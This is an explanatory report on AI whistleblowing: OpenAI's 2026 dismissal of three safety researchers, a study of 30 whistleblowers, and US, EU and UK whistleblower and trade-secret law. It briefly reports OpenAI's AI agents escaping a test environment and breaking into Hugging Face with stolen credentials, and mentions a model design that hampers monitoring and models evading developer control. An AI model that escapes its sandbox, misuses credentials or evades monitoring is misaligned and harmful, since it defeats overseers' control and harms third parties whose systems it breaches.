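Insiders also spoke out without resigning. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for the ability to pace AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Signing in such numbers makes it hard to single anyone out, but so many people, and then their employers, will usually agree only on something fairly general.

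### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said on a podcast that he had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it removed Altman, and that he had written a memo criticising the company's security. He said the supposed leak was a planning document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after taking out anything sensitive. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi found the account troubling if true and complete, but warned that it was only one side. OpenAI has said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised did not lead to his departure.

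The 2026 dispute followed a more serious incident. In July OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had got out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face with stolen credentials. The company brought in the evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 September the news site The Information reported concerns about OpenAI's new Astra model, including that its design made it harder to monitor.

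On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI about the agents. It cited new reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI might have limited the independent audit and that the agents' operation was broader than the company had acknowledged.

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Tomek Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) summarises a CNBC report that all three had posted on X in September about safety concerns or in favour of pacing AI development.

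#### What OpenAI said

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In a 9 October post quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it added that it had dismissed them after a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies. It told reporters that it had found a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* that the company did not link the dismissals to the contacts with METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

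An internal memo attributed to a research leader praised the three researchers' contributions to safety and denied that OpenAI had retaliated. When TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken and how OpenAI protects staff who speak up, the company did not answer directly.

#### What the researchers said

The three published a four-page letter on 8 October, addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking the concerns about Astra to The Information or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also said that talk inside and outside the company about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the week before.

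Much of the letter concerns METR. It describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and says that OpenAI was developing its internal policies during it. According to the letter, Korbak believed that those policies and the company's norms allowed him to communicate closely with the evaluators. He wrote separately that OpenAI gave those contacts as its reason in a meeting but never in writing. After the meeting, a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

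Balesni's case concerns his work with other companies on keeping advanced models monitorable, so that people can check what a model is doing and why. According to the letter, he had the support of board members and executives, checked in with his managers throughout, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

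Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She wrote that the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

In the letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, to carry out its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and to protect open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. They feared that the company would use their dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving auditors much narrower access. In its memo, OpenAI agreed with the recommendations. It also told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

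#### What is still unknown

OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled, which rules they broke or who received the material. No outside reviewer has publicly checked either account. The company may have good reasons to keep details of a personnel investigation private, but without those details the public cannot check the accusation.

The two accounts overlap more than the tone of the argument suggests. Korbak acknowledges close contact with METR, Balesni acknowledges sharing edited material outside the company, and Wang acknowledges opening an email she should not have seen. All three say they had permission or acted in good faith. The dispute is therefore largely about what OpenAI had allowed, how clearly it had said so, and whether the researchers have left anything out.

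Even proof that the three broke a rule would not fully settle whether OpenAI retaliated against them, because a company can enforce a real rule against people it already wants to remove while overlooking the same conduct in others. Finding out whether OpenAI did this would require the written policies in force that summer, the messages exchanged with METR, and a record of how the company treated other employees who had done similar things. The dismissals came soon after the three had spoken publicly about safety, which is a reason to ask for those records. The timing proves little by itself, because people who work with outside evaluators also have more chances to break disclosure rules.

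The effect on other staff is equally uncertain. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups. Nobody has published evidence on how many colleagues agree, and people who are afraid to speak would be hard to count. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, whoever is right about the dismissals, AI companies alone decide for now what the public learns about their safety incidents.

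On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats had written to Altman. They asked him to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep the company's models paused until there was independent oversight. The letter put political pressure on OpenAI but was not a finding about the three dismissals.

### Thirty whistleblowers from other industries

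A few disputed cases cannot show what usually happens to people who speak up. Beri and Baker looked for a broader pattern in other industries by studying 30 whistleblowers, whose shift from internal to external reporting was described earlier. They took cases from 1970 onwards from lists on Wikipedia and from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that supports whistleblowers. For each person, they filled in 58 fields, such as age, employer, motive and consequences, using interviews, news reports and academic work. A case usually took between 90 minutes and three hours to research.

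Many of the figures are ranges because some facts were missing. Beri and Baker found retaliation in 17 cases and could not rule it out in three more, so they put the rate at 57–67%. Harassment was the most common form, at 27–37%, followed by unjust dismissal at 20–30%. Four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% and improved those of 17–30%, including Erin Brockovich, who exposed water pollution by a Californian energy company and received $2.5 million from the settlement.

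At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) appeared to have some moral motive. The evidence on the other four was unclear, so Beri and Baker could not rule out a moral motive for anyone. At least a third of the whistleblowers also seemed to hold a grudge, and 27% had some financial incentive. Because people like to describe themselves as principled, Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and left a field blank when they were unsure. This makes the finding more credible, but motives are still hard to infer from press coverage years later.

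An employer who finds that a whistleblower is resentful has therefore learned little about whether the person is also acting on principle, and neither motive determines whether the allegation is true. Before speaking out, at least 43% of the study's sample had to overcome fear of retaliation, at least 47% social pressure, and at least 40% doubt that anyone would act on the report. People who doubt that their managers will act have an obvious reason to turn to outside bodies, but the data cannot show that this doubt caused the shift towards them.

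The sample cannot support precise estimates for whistleblowers in general. With only 30 cases, chance alone could move the retaliation figure by about 17 percentage points either way, even if the lists were representative. The lists favour famous, successful cases, so they leave out people whose managers quietly fixed the problem and people whose employers silenced them, omissions that bias the retaliation figure in opposite directions. Only four of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, probably also because the lists favour famous cases and anonymous sources seldom become famous.

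Another difficulty in applying the results to AI is that the wrongdoing was usually still going on, whereas Coxon and the signatories of the Right to Warn letter were mainly warning about harm that had not happened yet. The wrongdoing was most often fraud or a safety violation, and at least 90% of the whistleblowers fully understood its general nature. An employer can dispute a forecast more easily than a forged invoice, and a regulator may have no power to act on a forecast.

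#### What Beri and Baker recommend

Beri and Baker use their results to design a government whistleblower office for the AI industry. Two of their ten recommendations are that the office pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty that follows from their reports, and that penalties be high enough to outweigh the gains from breaking the law. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and pays 10–30%. They suggest a higher share for AI because a whistleblower may be giving up an unusually lucrative career in a small industry where people know one another.

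The SEC's whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. But only five people in the sample had a financial incentive from outside their organisation, so the case for rewards rests mainly on that record, experiments and economic theory. The reward must also be smaller than the penalty, or a company and an employee could break the law together, collect the reward and share the profit.

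One objection to rewards is that they would attract false reports. Beri and Baker reply that a false report does damage mainly if it succeeds, because companies that expect punishment whatever they do have less reason to obey the law. This puts a heavy burden on the people who screen the reports. The SEC received about 24,980 reports in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Critics say its team of 30 to 50 is far too small. Money might also crowd out moral motives. Experiments on this have had mixed results, and Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of paying probably outweigh the drawbacks.

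They would forbid retaliation against people who come forward, preferably with an agency that enforces the ban without waiting for a complaint, and offer witness protection to anyone threatened with violence. People could report anonymously through a lawyer or a website, and the office would secure its computers so that their names did not leak. The office would also need adequate staff and funding, publicity and training so that employees knew it existed, and public endorsements that gave them a reason to trust it.

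The last recommendation is an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken a rule. Many whistleblowers in the sample seemed to be making decisions under severe stress, and violations of AI rules may be hard to recognise before a system is in use. The service could also help insiders concerned about conduct that breaks no law. Rewards could not help them, because rewards are a share of a penalty and lawful conduct carries no penalty.

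## What whistleblower law protects

An American employer can usually dismiss someone at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower statutes forbid employers to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish someone for making certain reports, known as protected disclosures. Ordinary employment and contract law governs anything else an insider says. The constitutional right to free speech is little help because it restrains the government, not private companies.

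These statutes mostly help whistleblowers after they have been harmed. A company can still dismiss a whistleblower, who then has to bring a claim and show that the disclosure led to the dismissal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and she might struggle to prove hers in court.

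Legislators also wrote these statutes with information in mind, and publishing a model's weights carries separate liability.

### Four tests

Most whistleblower statutes apply four tests, and failing any one of them can cost a person the protection.

A whistleblower statute protects only the groups it names. These nearly always include employees, sometimes include contractors, former staff and board members, and rarely include unpaid researchers. AI companies rely on contractors and outside testers to find dangerous behaviour in their models, so a law limited to employees leaves unprotected some of the people most likely to see it.

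To be protected, a concern must usually be about a breach of law, and some statutes cover only a particular kind of breach, such as fraud against investors. A few statutes also cover serious dangers, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

The recipient of a disclosure has to be on the statute's list, which typically includes managers and public authorities but not newspapers. An employee with good evidence of a crime can therefore lose her protection by telling the wrong person first.

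Finally, the speaker has to believe the accusation, though she need not prove it. A "reasonable belief" standard also requires that someone with her knowledge and training could have believed the same, so it protects reasonable mistakes. A "good faith" standard usually requires only honesty. Blake Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient would have met the good faith standard, but perhaps not the reasonable belief standard.

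### Dangers that break no law

The subject-matter test causes AI insiders the most trouble. Legislators wrote most whistleblower laws to help enforce other laws, so they protected reports of lawbreaking. That works in banking or aviation, where detailed rules cover most of what can go badly wrong, but few rules yet cover what an AI company may train or use internally. The Right to Warn letter said in 2024 that ordinary protections did not help its signatories, because the risks they feared were not illegal.

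Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in as an example. If an OpenAI employee had seen it coming and warned a government body, it is unclear whether any American law would have protected her, because she would have been reporting a weakness in a test rather than an offence.

The usual remedy is to also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Congress has used that phrase for decades in the law covering federal civil servants. To decide whether a worry qualifies, the federal appeals court that hears most of those cases weighs how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A warning that a particular model can help strangers make a pathogen could meet that standard. Jacob Coxon's warning that the whole industry is gambling with people's lives probably could not, however well founded, because it points to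 no specific danger that an official could inspect.

### Federal protections in the United States

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. It has dozens of statutes for particular industries and offences, and an AI insider has to find one that covers their case.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 includes the danger standard but covers only federal employees. A government scientist who tests models therefore has broader protection than someone who does the same tests at a private laboratory, although other statutes limit what officials may reveal about companies' secrets. The Occupational Safety and Health Act protects private employees who complain about hazards in their own workplace, but it does little for those worried about the harm a model will do to people outside it.

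Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, comes closest to a general law for corporate staff. It covers companies that have publicly traded shares or must file reports with the SEC. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be shareholder, mail, wire or bank fraud, or a breach of SEC rules. The report can go to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the company with authority to investigate. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added larger remedies, including double back pay, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that only employees who have first reported to the SEC can use them.

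These laws cover an AI safety concern only if it is also a concern about fraud. An employee could report executives for telling investors that a model had passed a test it had failed, but she would have nothing to report under Sarbanes-Oxley if they disclosed the failure and went ahead with the model anyway.

### Agreements to keep quiet

Many insiders never get as far as a retaliation claim, because they have signed a contract that seems to forbid speaking out. A non-disclosure agreement bars someone from sharing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement, such as the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, bars criticism even if it reveals no secret. Courts often refuse to enforce such terms against a person who has reported a crime to the authorities, but an employee deciding whether to speak may not know that and cannot be sure how a court would rule. Sayidali and colleagues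 cite a March report in which the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that broad agreements discourage people from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC's staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act against a company over the wording of a contract, even if the company has not silenced anyone. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 financial year, including one with an $18 million penalty.

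The rule also applies to private companies. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI, alleging that its agreements required staff to get permission before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Senator Chuck Grassley also raised the agreements in a letter to Sam Altman. The rule covers only conversations with the SEC about securities law, so it would not free an employee to tell a health agency about a model that helps people make weapons.

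### Boeing's auditors and the press

The leading American decision on whistleblowers who go to the press is *Tides v. Boeing*. Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann were auditors at Boeing who tested the computer controls that its financial reporting depended on. They told managers that the company was pressing auditors for favourable results. They also spoke to a reporter at the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, which published an article on the company's computer security in July 2007. Boeing fired both men for giving information to the press without permission.

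The auditors sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects employees who provide information, or cause others to provide it, to three kinds of recipient listed in the law. They argued that telling a reporter was a way to get information to members of Congress and regulators, who read newspapers. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected this argument in 2011. The judges reasoned that Congress could have added the press to the list, and that the auditors' reading would make the list almost pointless. They contrasted Sarbanes-Oxley with the law for federal employees, which protects "any disclosure" of qualifying information.

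That difference helped Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal. In 2003 he told a television reporter that the government planned to cut marshals from long flights during a hijacking alert. The government fired him, but the Supreme Court ruled for him in 2015 because an agency regulation, not a statute, had barred the disclosure. If MacLean had worked for an airline and sued under a law like Sarbanes-Oxley, he would probably have lost.

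*Tides* interprets one statute, but the court that decided it also covers California, where several of the largest AI developers are based. Newer laws list who can receive a protected disclosure in much the same way. An insider's earlier complaints to managers can still be protected, but they won't save her job if the employer can show that it dismissed her for talking to the press.

### California's Labor Code and SB 53

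California has long had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. An employee who has reasonable cause to believe that something breaks the law may report it to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. She may also testify before a public body holding an inquiry. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies two gaps that matter for AI. The section does not cover contractors or reports of dangers that break no law.

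The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, partly closes the second gap. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, with heavier requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills someone.

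The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must be able to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
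- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from the federal government's lawful activities. It also does not include a seizure of power. An engineer who found that colleagues were training a model to serve one executive could not report it as a catastrophic risk unless she could connect it to one of the three routes. LawAI points out that the second route does not cover a person who deliberately directs a model to commit a crime, however many people the crime might hurt.

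The rest of SB 53 might protect an employee better. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it, and it forbids materially false statements about their compliance. A developer that breaks its framework now violates California law, so section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects any employee who reports the violation, whether or not she works in safety. If the framework promised controls on who could alter a model, secret training might violate it.

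A covered employee may report a danger to the Attorney General, a "federal authority", her superiors, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The statute does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The statute also does not expressly protect anyone who warns the public, even of an imminent danger.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, and at least once a quarter they must show the reports and responses to officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Two weaknesses could deter people from using the process. Nothing expressly forbids the company from working out who wrote a report, which may be easy if only a few people can use the channel. Also, anyone can use the channel in good faith, but the ban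 on retaliation covers only those who had reasonable cause for their report. An honest employee with weak grounds could therefore use the process properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

The rules of proof are more favourable to employees. Under the section's current text on FindLaw, an employee must show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues. In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers, these rules would put pressure on the company to produce its reasons and records. But the researchers would first have to identify a disclosure that the law protects, and California's list does not include contact with METR, an outside evaluator.

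The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, far too little to deter one with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit by the employee is the more serious threat. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53, unlike most other whistleblower laws, does not specify back pay or damages. She adds that California courts already let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, and that suing on that basis may be easier for some of them.

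### The argument over late amendments

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected more people. A California Legislature analysis of one version describes protections for employees and contractors. San Francisco Public Press found that drafts had also covered board members and corporate officers, and that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the protections to employees with safety duties. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on the changes. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, later said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to say who had taken part.

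Several early supporters were unhappy. The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers in the technology industry, was concerned about the narrower group. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, argued that an employee could not know in advance whether a risk would cause enough damage to qualify. That June, a panel of experts convened by California's governor had recommended much wider coverage.

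The statute uses critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, to define whose jobs qualify for protection, but the people in those jobs can report more than such incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger before anything happens, as well as any breach of the transparency rules, and they need only reasonable cause, not proof. San Francisco Public Press therefore overstates the problem when it reports that staff gain protection only if a safety issue has already caused injury or death or threatens a catastrophe. The same article suggests that a clause about falling share prices limits what a whistleblower can recover, but in context the clause more plausibly stops a fall in a company's value from counting towards the $1 billion threshold.

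Rosenberg's objection to the threshold is stronger. Nobody can say with confidence whether a new model's flaw would hurt 40 people or 400, and an employee who is unsure may stay silent. LawAI worries about this too, and about who is covered. A court might protect anyone who works on information security, or only the few people whose job is to address catastrophic risk.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version to San Francisco Public Press. He argued that the more people can claim protection, the more will use it unfairly, and that companies have a legitimate interest in keeping their trade secrets and not being drawn into disputes. LawAI also sees an advantage in limiting the right to people who assess these risks for a living, since their reports are likely to be better informed.

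The worry about unfair claims has some merit, because a dismissed employee could use a weak safety concern as leverage. The trade secrets argument is less persuasive, since SB 53 protects only reports made inside the company or to public authorities, and covering contractors would not have allowed anyone to publish a secret. The limit is also not obviously needed to keep reports informed. An engineer who stumbles on something alarming may know less about biological weapons than the safety team does, but she may be the only person who has seen it.

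### New York and Illinois

The final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has sections on transparency, incident reports and penalties, but none on whistleblowers, and it leaves existing rights unchanged. The bill did contain a ban on retaliation in May 2025, as Whistleblower Network News reported in *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025).

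New York's existing whistleblower protections are unusually broad. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects employees who report any activity they reasonably believe is unlawful or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Before the state amended the section, employees had to show an actual violation, according to Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021). The section also covers independent contractors, according to JD Supra. Employees and contractors can report to a supervisor or to a public body, which includes Congress and the state legislature.

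Under New York's whistleblower law, someone who goes to a public body must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists exceptions, including when the whistleblower reasonably believes that a supervisor would destroy evidence, or already knows and will not act. New York's AI statute has no whistleblower provisions, but the state's whistleblower law protects more people over a wider range of AI dangers than the statute California wrote specifically for AI whistleblowers.

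Illinois's new AI law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, it both provides whistleblower protections and internal reporting for covered employees and amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports that a company has broken the new rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a covered employee almost exactly as California does and uses the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

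General whistleblower law may matter more here too. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report what they believe in good faith to be a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. This makes Illinois another exception to the pattern Sayidali and colleagues describe, in which states other than New York protect only reports of legal violations. An Illinois employee can rely on the amended Act even if they do not work on safety or their concern falls short of a catastrophe.

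### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress is considering a national version, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role and whichever company pays them.

The bill protects reports of two kinds of problem. An "AI violation" is a breach of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. A security engineer who thought her company was guarding its model weights carelessly could therefore report this to the government without having to show that it was illegal.

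A person could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or someone else working for the employer who has authority to investigate. The list does not name journalists or outside evaluators, although an evaluator the company had hired to investigate an incident might count as working for the employer.

Whistleblowers would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Those who won would get their jobs back, double back pay and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force a dispute into private arbitration.

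The bill has support but has made little progress as a standalone bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chair of the committee responsible for the bill, arguing that insiders' most useful disclosures had often concerned conduct "dangerous but not yet illegal". Legisletter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, listed no action after the referral to committee. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

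Sayidali and colleagues want three additions. They would make it an offence to impose a silencing agreement, as the SEC's rule does. SB 53 already does something similar for California's covered employees by forbidding developers to make contracts that prevent protected reports. They would also protect unpaid researchers and invited testers, whom a company can punish by closing their accounts. Finally, they would name the loss of equity as a form of retaliation. S. 1792 forbids discrimination "in any other manner", which might include taking back shares, but an employee with millions at stake would have to wait years for a court to confirm that.

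*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law. It also protects lawful disclosures under the statute for federal employees, which includes the danger standard, but a court would have to decide whether private staff could rely on a law written for civil servants. Another section would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If that removed SB 53's duties, Californian employees would lose the right to report breaches of them. General laws such as New York's section 740 would be more likely to survive because they do not single out AI.

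### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The article took effect on 2 August 2026. The Directive sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law, so details differ between countries.

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers far more people than any American law. Employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, job applicants, former staff and people working for contractors or suppliers can qualify if they learned of the problem through work. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation for the report, which matters when couples work in the same small industry.

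The disclosure must concern a breach of EU law in a listed field, including a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it also counts as a breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. However, the Act's duties depend largely on a model being on the European market, so it is harder to show a breach when a company uses a model only internally.

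To be protected, people need reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. They can report through an internal channel or directly to a public authority. They can go public only under certain conditions. One is that an authority has taken no appropriate action within three months of their report, or six in complicated cases. Another is that they have reasonable grounds to see an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They can also go straight to the public if an authority would probably not deal with the breach, perhaps because it is colluding with the company, or if reporting to it would expose them to retaliation.

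A European insider can therefore sometimes go to a newspaper and keep her legal protection, which no American statute discussed here offers to private employees. She also has a defence against claims that she broke a confidentiality agreement, if she reasonably thought the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach of law. The Directive is less useful to someone who works in San Francisco. She could write to the European Commission about a model sold in Europe, but a European court would have little power to get her job back.

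### The United Kingdom

In Britain, the Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm, including a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger need not be illegal or catastrophic. The Act covers employees, agency staff and some contractors, but generally not people who are genuinely self-employed. It is the law most likely to matter to staff at Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

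The rules become stricter as the information moves further from the employer. A worker can tell her employer on the basis of reasonable belief alone. To tell an outside body on the government's list, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the subject falls within that body's remit. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive, which deals with dangers from work activities, and members of the House of Commons. An AI insider may have trouble matching her concern to a body's remit, because Britain divides AI regulation among existing agencies.

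The conditions are stricter still for telling anyone else, including a journalist. The worker must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances. She must also have raised the matter already, or reasonably fear retaliation, or, if no listed body covers the subject, fear that the employer will destroy the evidence. The Act relaxes these conditions for exceptionally serious failures. It also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, but it does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime.

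### One concern and five recipients

Suppose a safety researcher reasonably believes that the model her company will release next month could give strangers expert help in making a biological weapon that might kill thousands. The company has lied to nobody and followed its published framework, so as far as she knows it has broken no American law. The table gives her likely legal position under each law, assuming she works where that law applies. It also assumes that the evaluator is an independent nonprofit and that her employer has not authorised her to speak to it. Of the US laws in force, SB 53 would not cover her if she were an engineer with no safety duties, and only New York's would clearly cover her if she were a contractor.

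| Law | Manager | Regulator | Legislator | Outside evaluator | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No, because there is no fraud | No | No | No | No |
| California, section 1102.5 | No, because there is no breach of law | No | No | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes, if it is the Attorney General or a federal authority | Unclear for Congress; no for state legislators | No | No |
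| New York, section 740 | Yes | Yes, usually after trying to tell the employer | Yes, on the same condition | No | No |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| S. 1792 (a bill, not law) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for Congress | Probably not | No |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Yes, on the same condition | Only if she meets the conditions for going public | Only if she meets the conditions for going public | Only if she meets the conditions for going public |
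| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes, if it is on the list and the subject is within its remit | Yes for members of the House of Commons, if a listed body covers the subject | Only under the stricter conditions | Only under the stricter conditions |

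## How the law treats taking and publishing a model

Whistleblower statutes can protect a person's job after she reports a problem, but they do not make everything she does to expose it lawful. If a technician tells a health agency that her laboratory stores a virus carelessly, the law may well protect her job. It would not protect her if she mailed samples of the virus to strangers, even if she was right about the storage. Similarly, an employee may have a protected right to report a dangerous model but no right to publish it.

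American law has no specific offence of releasing an AI model. Prosecutors and companies would have to rely on laws about trade secrets, computers, exports and contracts, most of which legislators wrote with other kinds of theft in mind. Courts have had few chances to apply these laws to someone who published a model on grounds of conscience, so lawyers have to reason from cases about source code, chip designs and office files.

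### Immunity for confidential reports

A closed model's weights easily meet the legal definition of a trade secret. They are valuable because competitors do not have them, and developers restrict access and bind staff to confidentiality. Courts usually accept such precautions as reasonable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024).

In 2016 Congress created an immunity from federal and state trade secret liability for people who need to reveal a trade secret to report wrongdoing (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). A person may disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person may also include it in a sealed court filing. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality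 agreements, and those that do not lose the right to some damages and legal fees.

Someone who publishes weights cannot use this immunity, because it requires disclosure "in confidence" and a public post is not confidential. The section allows someone to disclose to an official "indirectly", but not through a newspaper, because that would not be in confidence either. The immunity also does not cover reports of a danger that involves no violation of law, and it does not excuse unlawful access to the material.

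Even a person who stays within these limits may have to defend herself in court. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because it was not yet clear what Loftus had taken or whether he planned to use it only to report a violation.

An insider might want to give officials the weights themselves, perhaps because a hidden loyalty in the model was evidence of a crime. Section 1833(b) seems to allow that, but this reading is untested, and the section gives immunity only under trade secret law. Katyal calls the secrecy of proprietary algorithms a central obstacle to holding companies to account and sees whistleblower protection as part of the answer. Congress has provided a narrow form of that protection, which covers disclosure only to officials,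 lawyers and judges.

### Theft of trade secrets

The main federal offence, under section 1832, carries up to 10 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied or passed on a trade secret without permission, and that she intended or knew that this would injure its owner. An employee who published her company's best model would struggle to deny either. But prosecutors must also prove that she intended to convert the secret "to the economic benefit of anyone other than the owner", which is much less clear when she gives the model to everyone and takes nothing for herself.

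The Justice Department's archived manual page *18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four* states that the government cannot prosecute someone under this section if she "does not intend for anyone to gain economically from the theft". The Congressional Research Service reads the statute the same way. A person who publishes weights only to expose or obstruct an abuse therefore has a serious defence.

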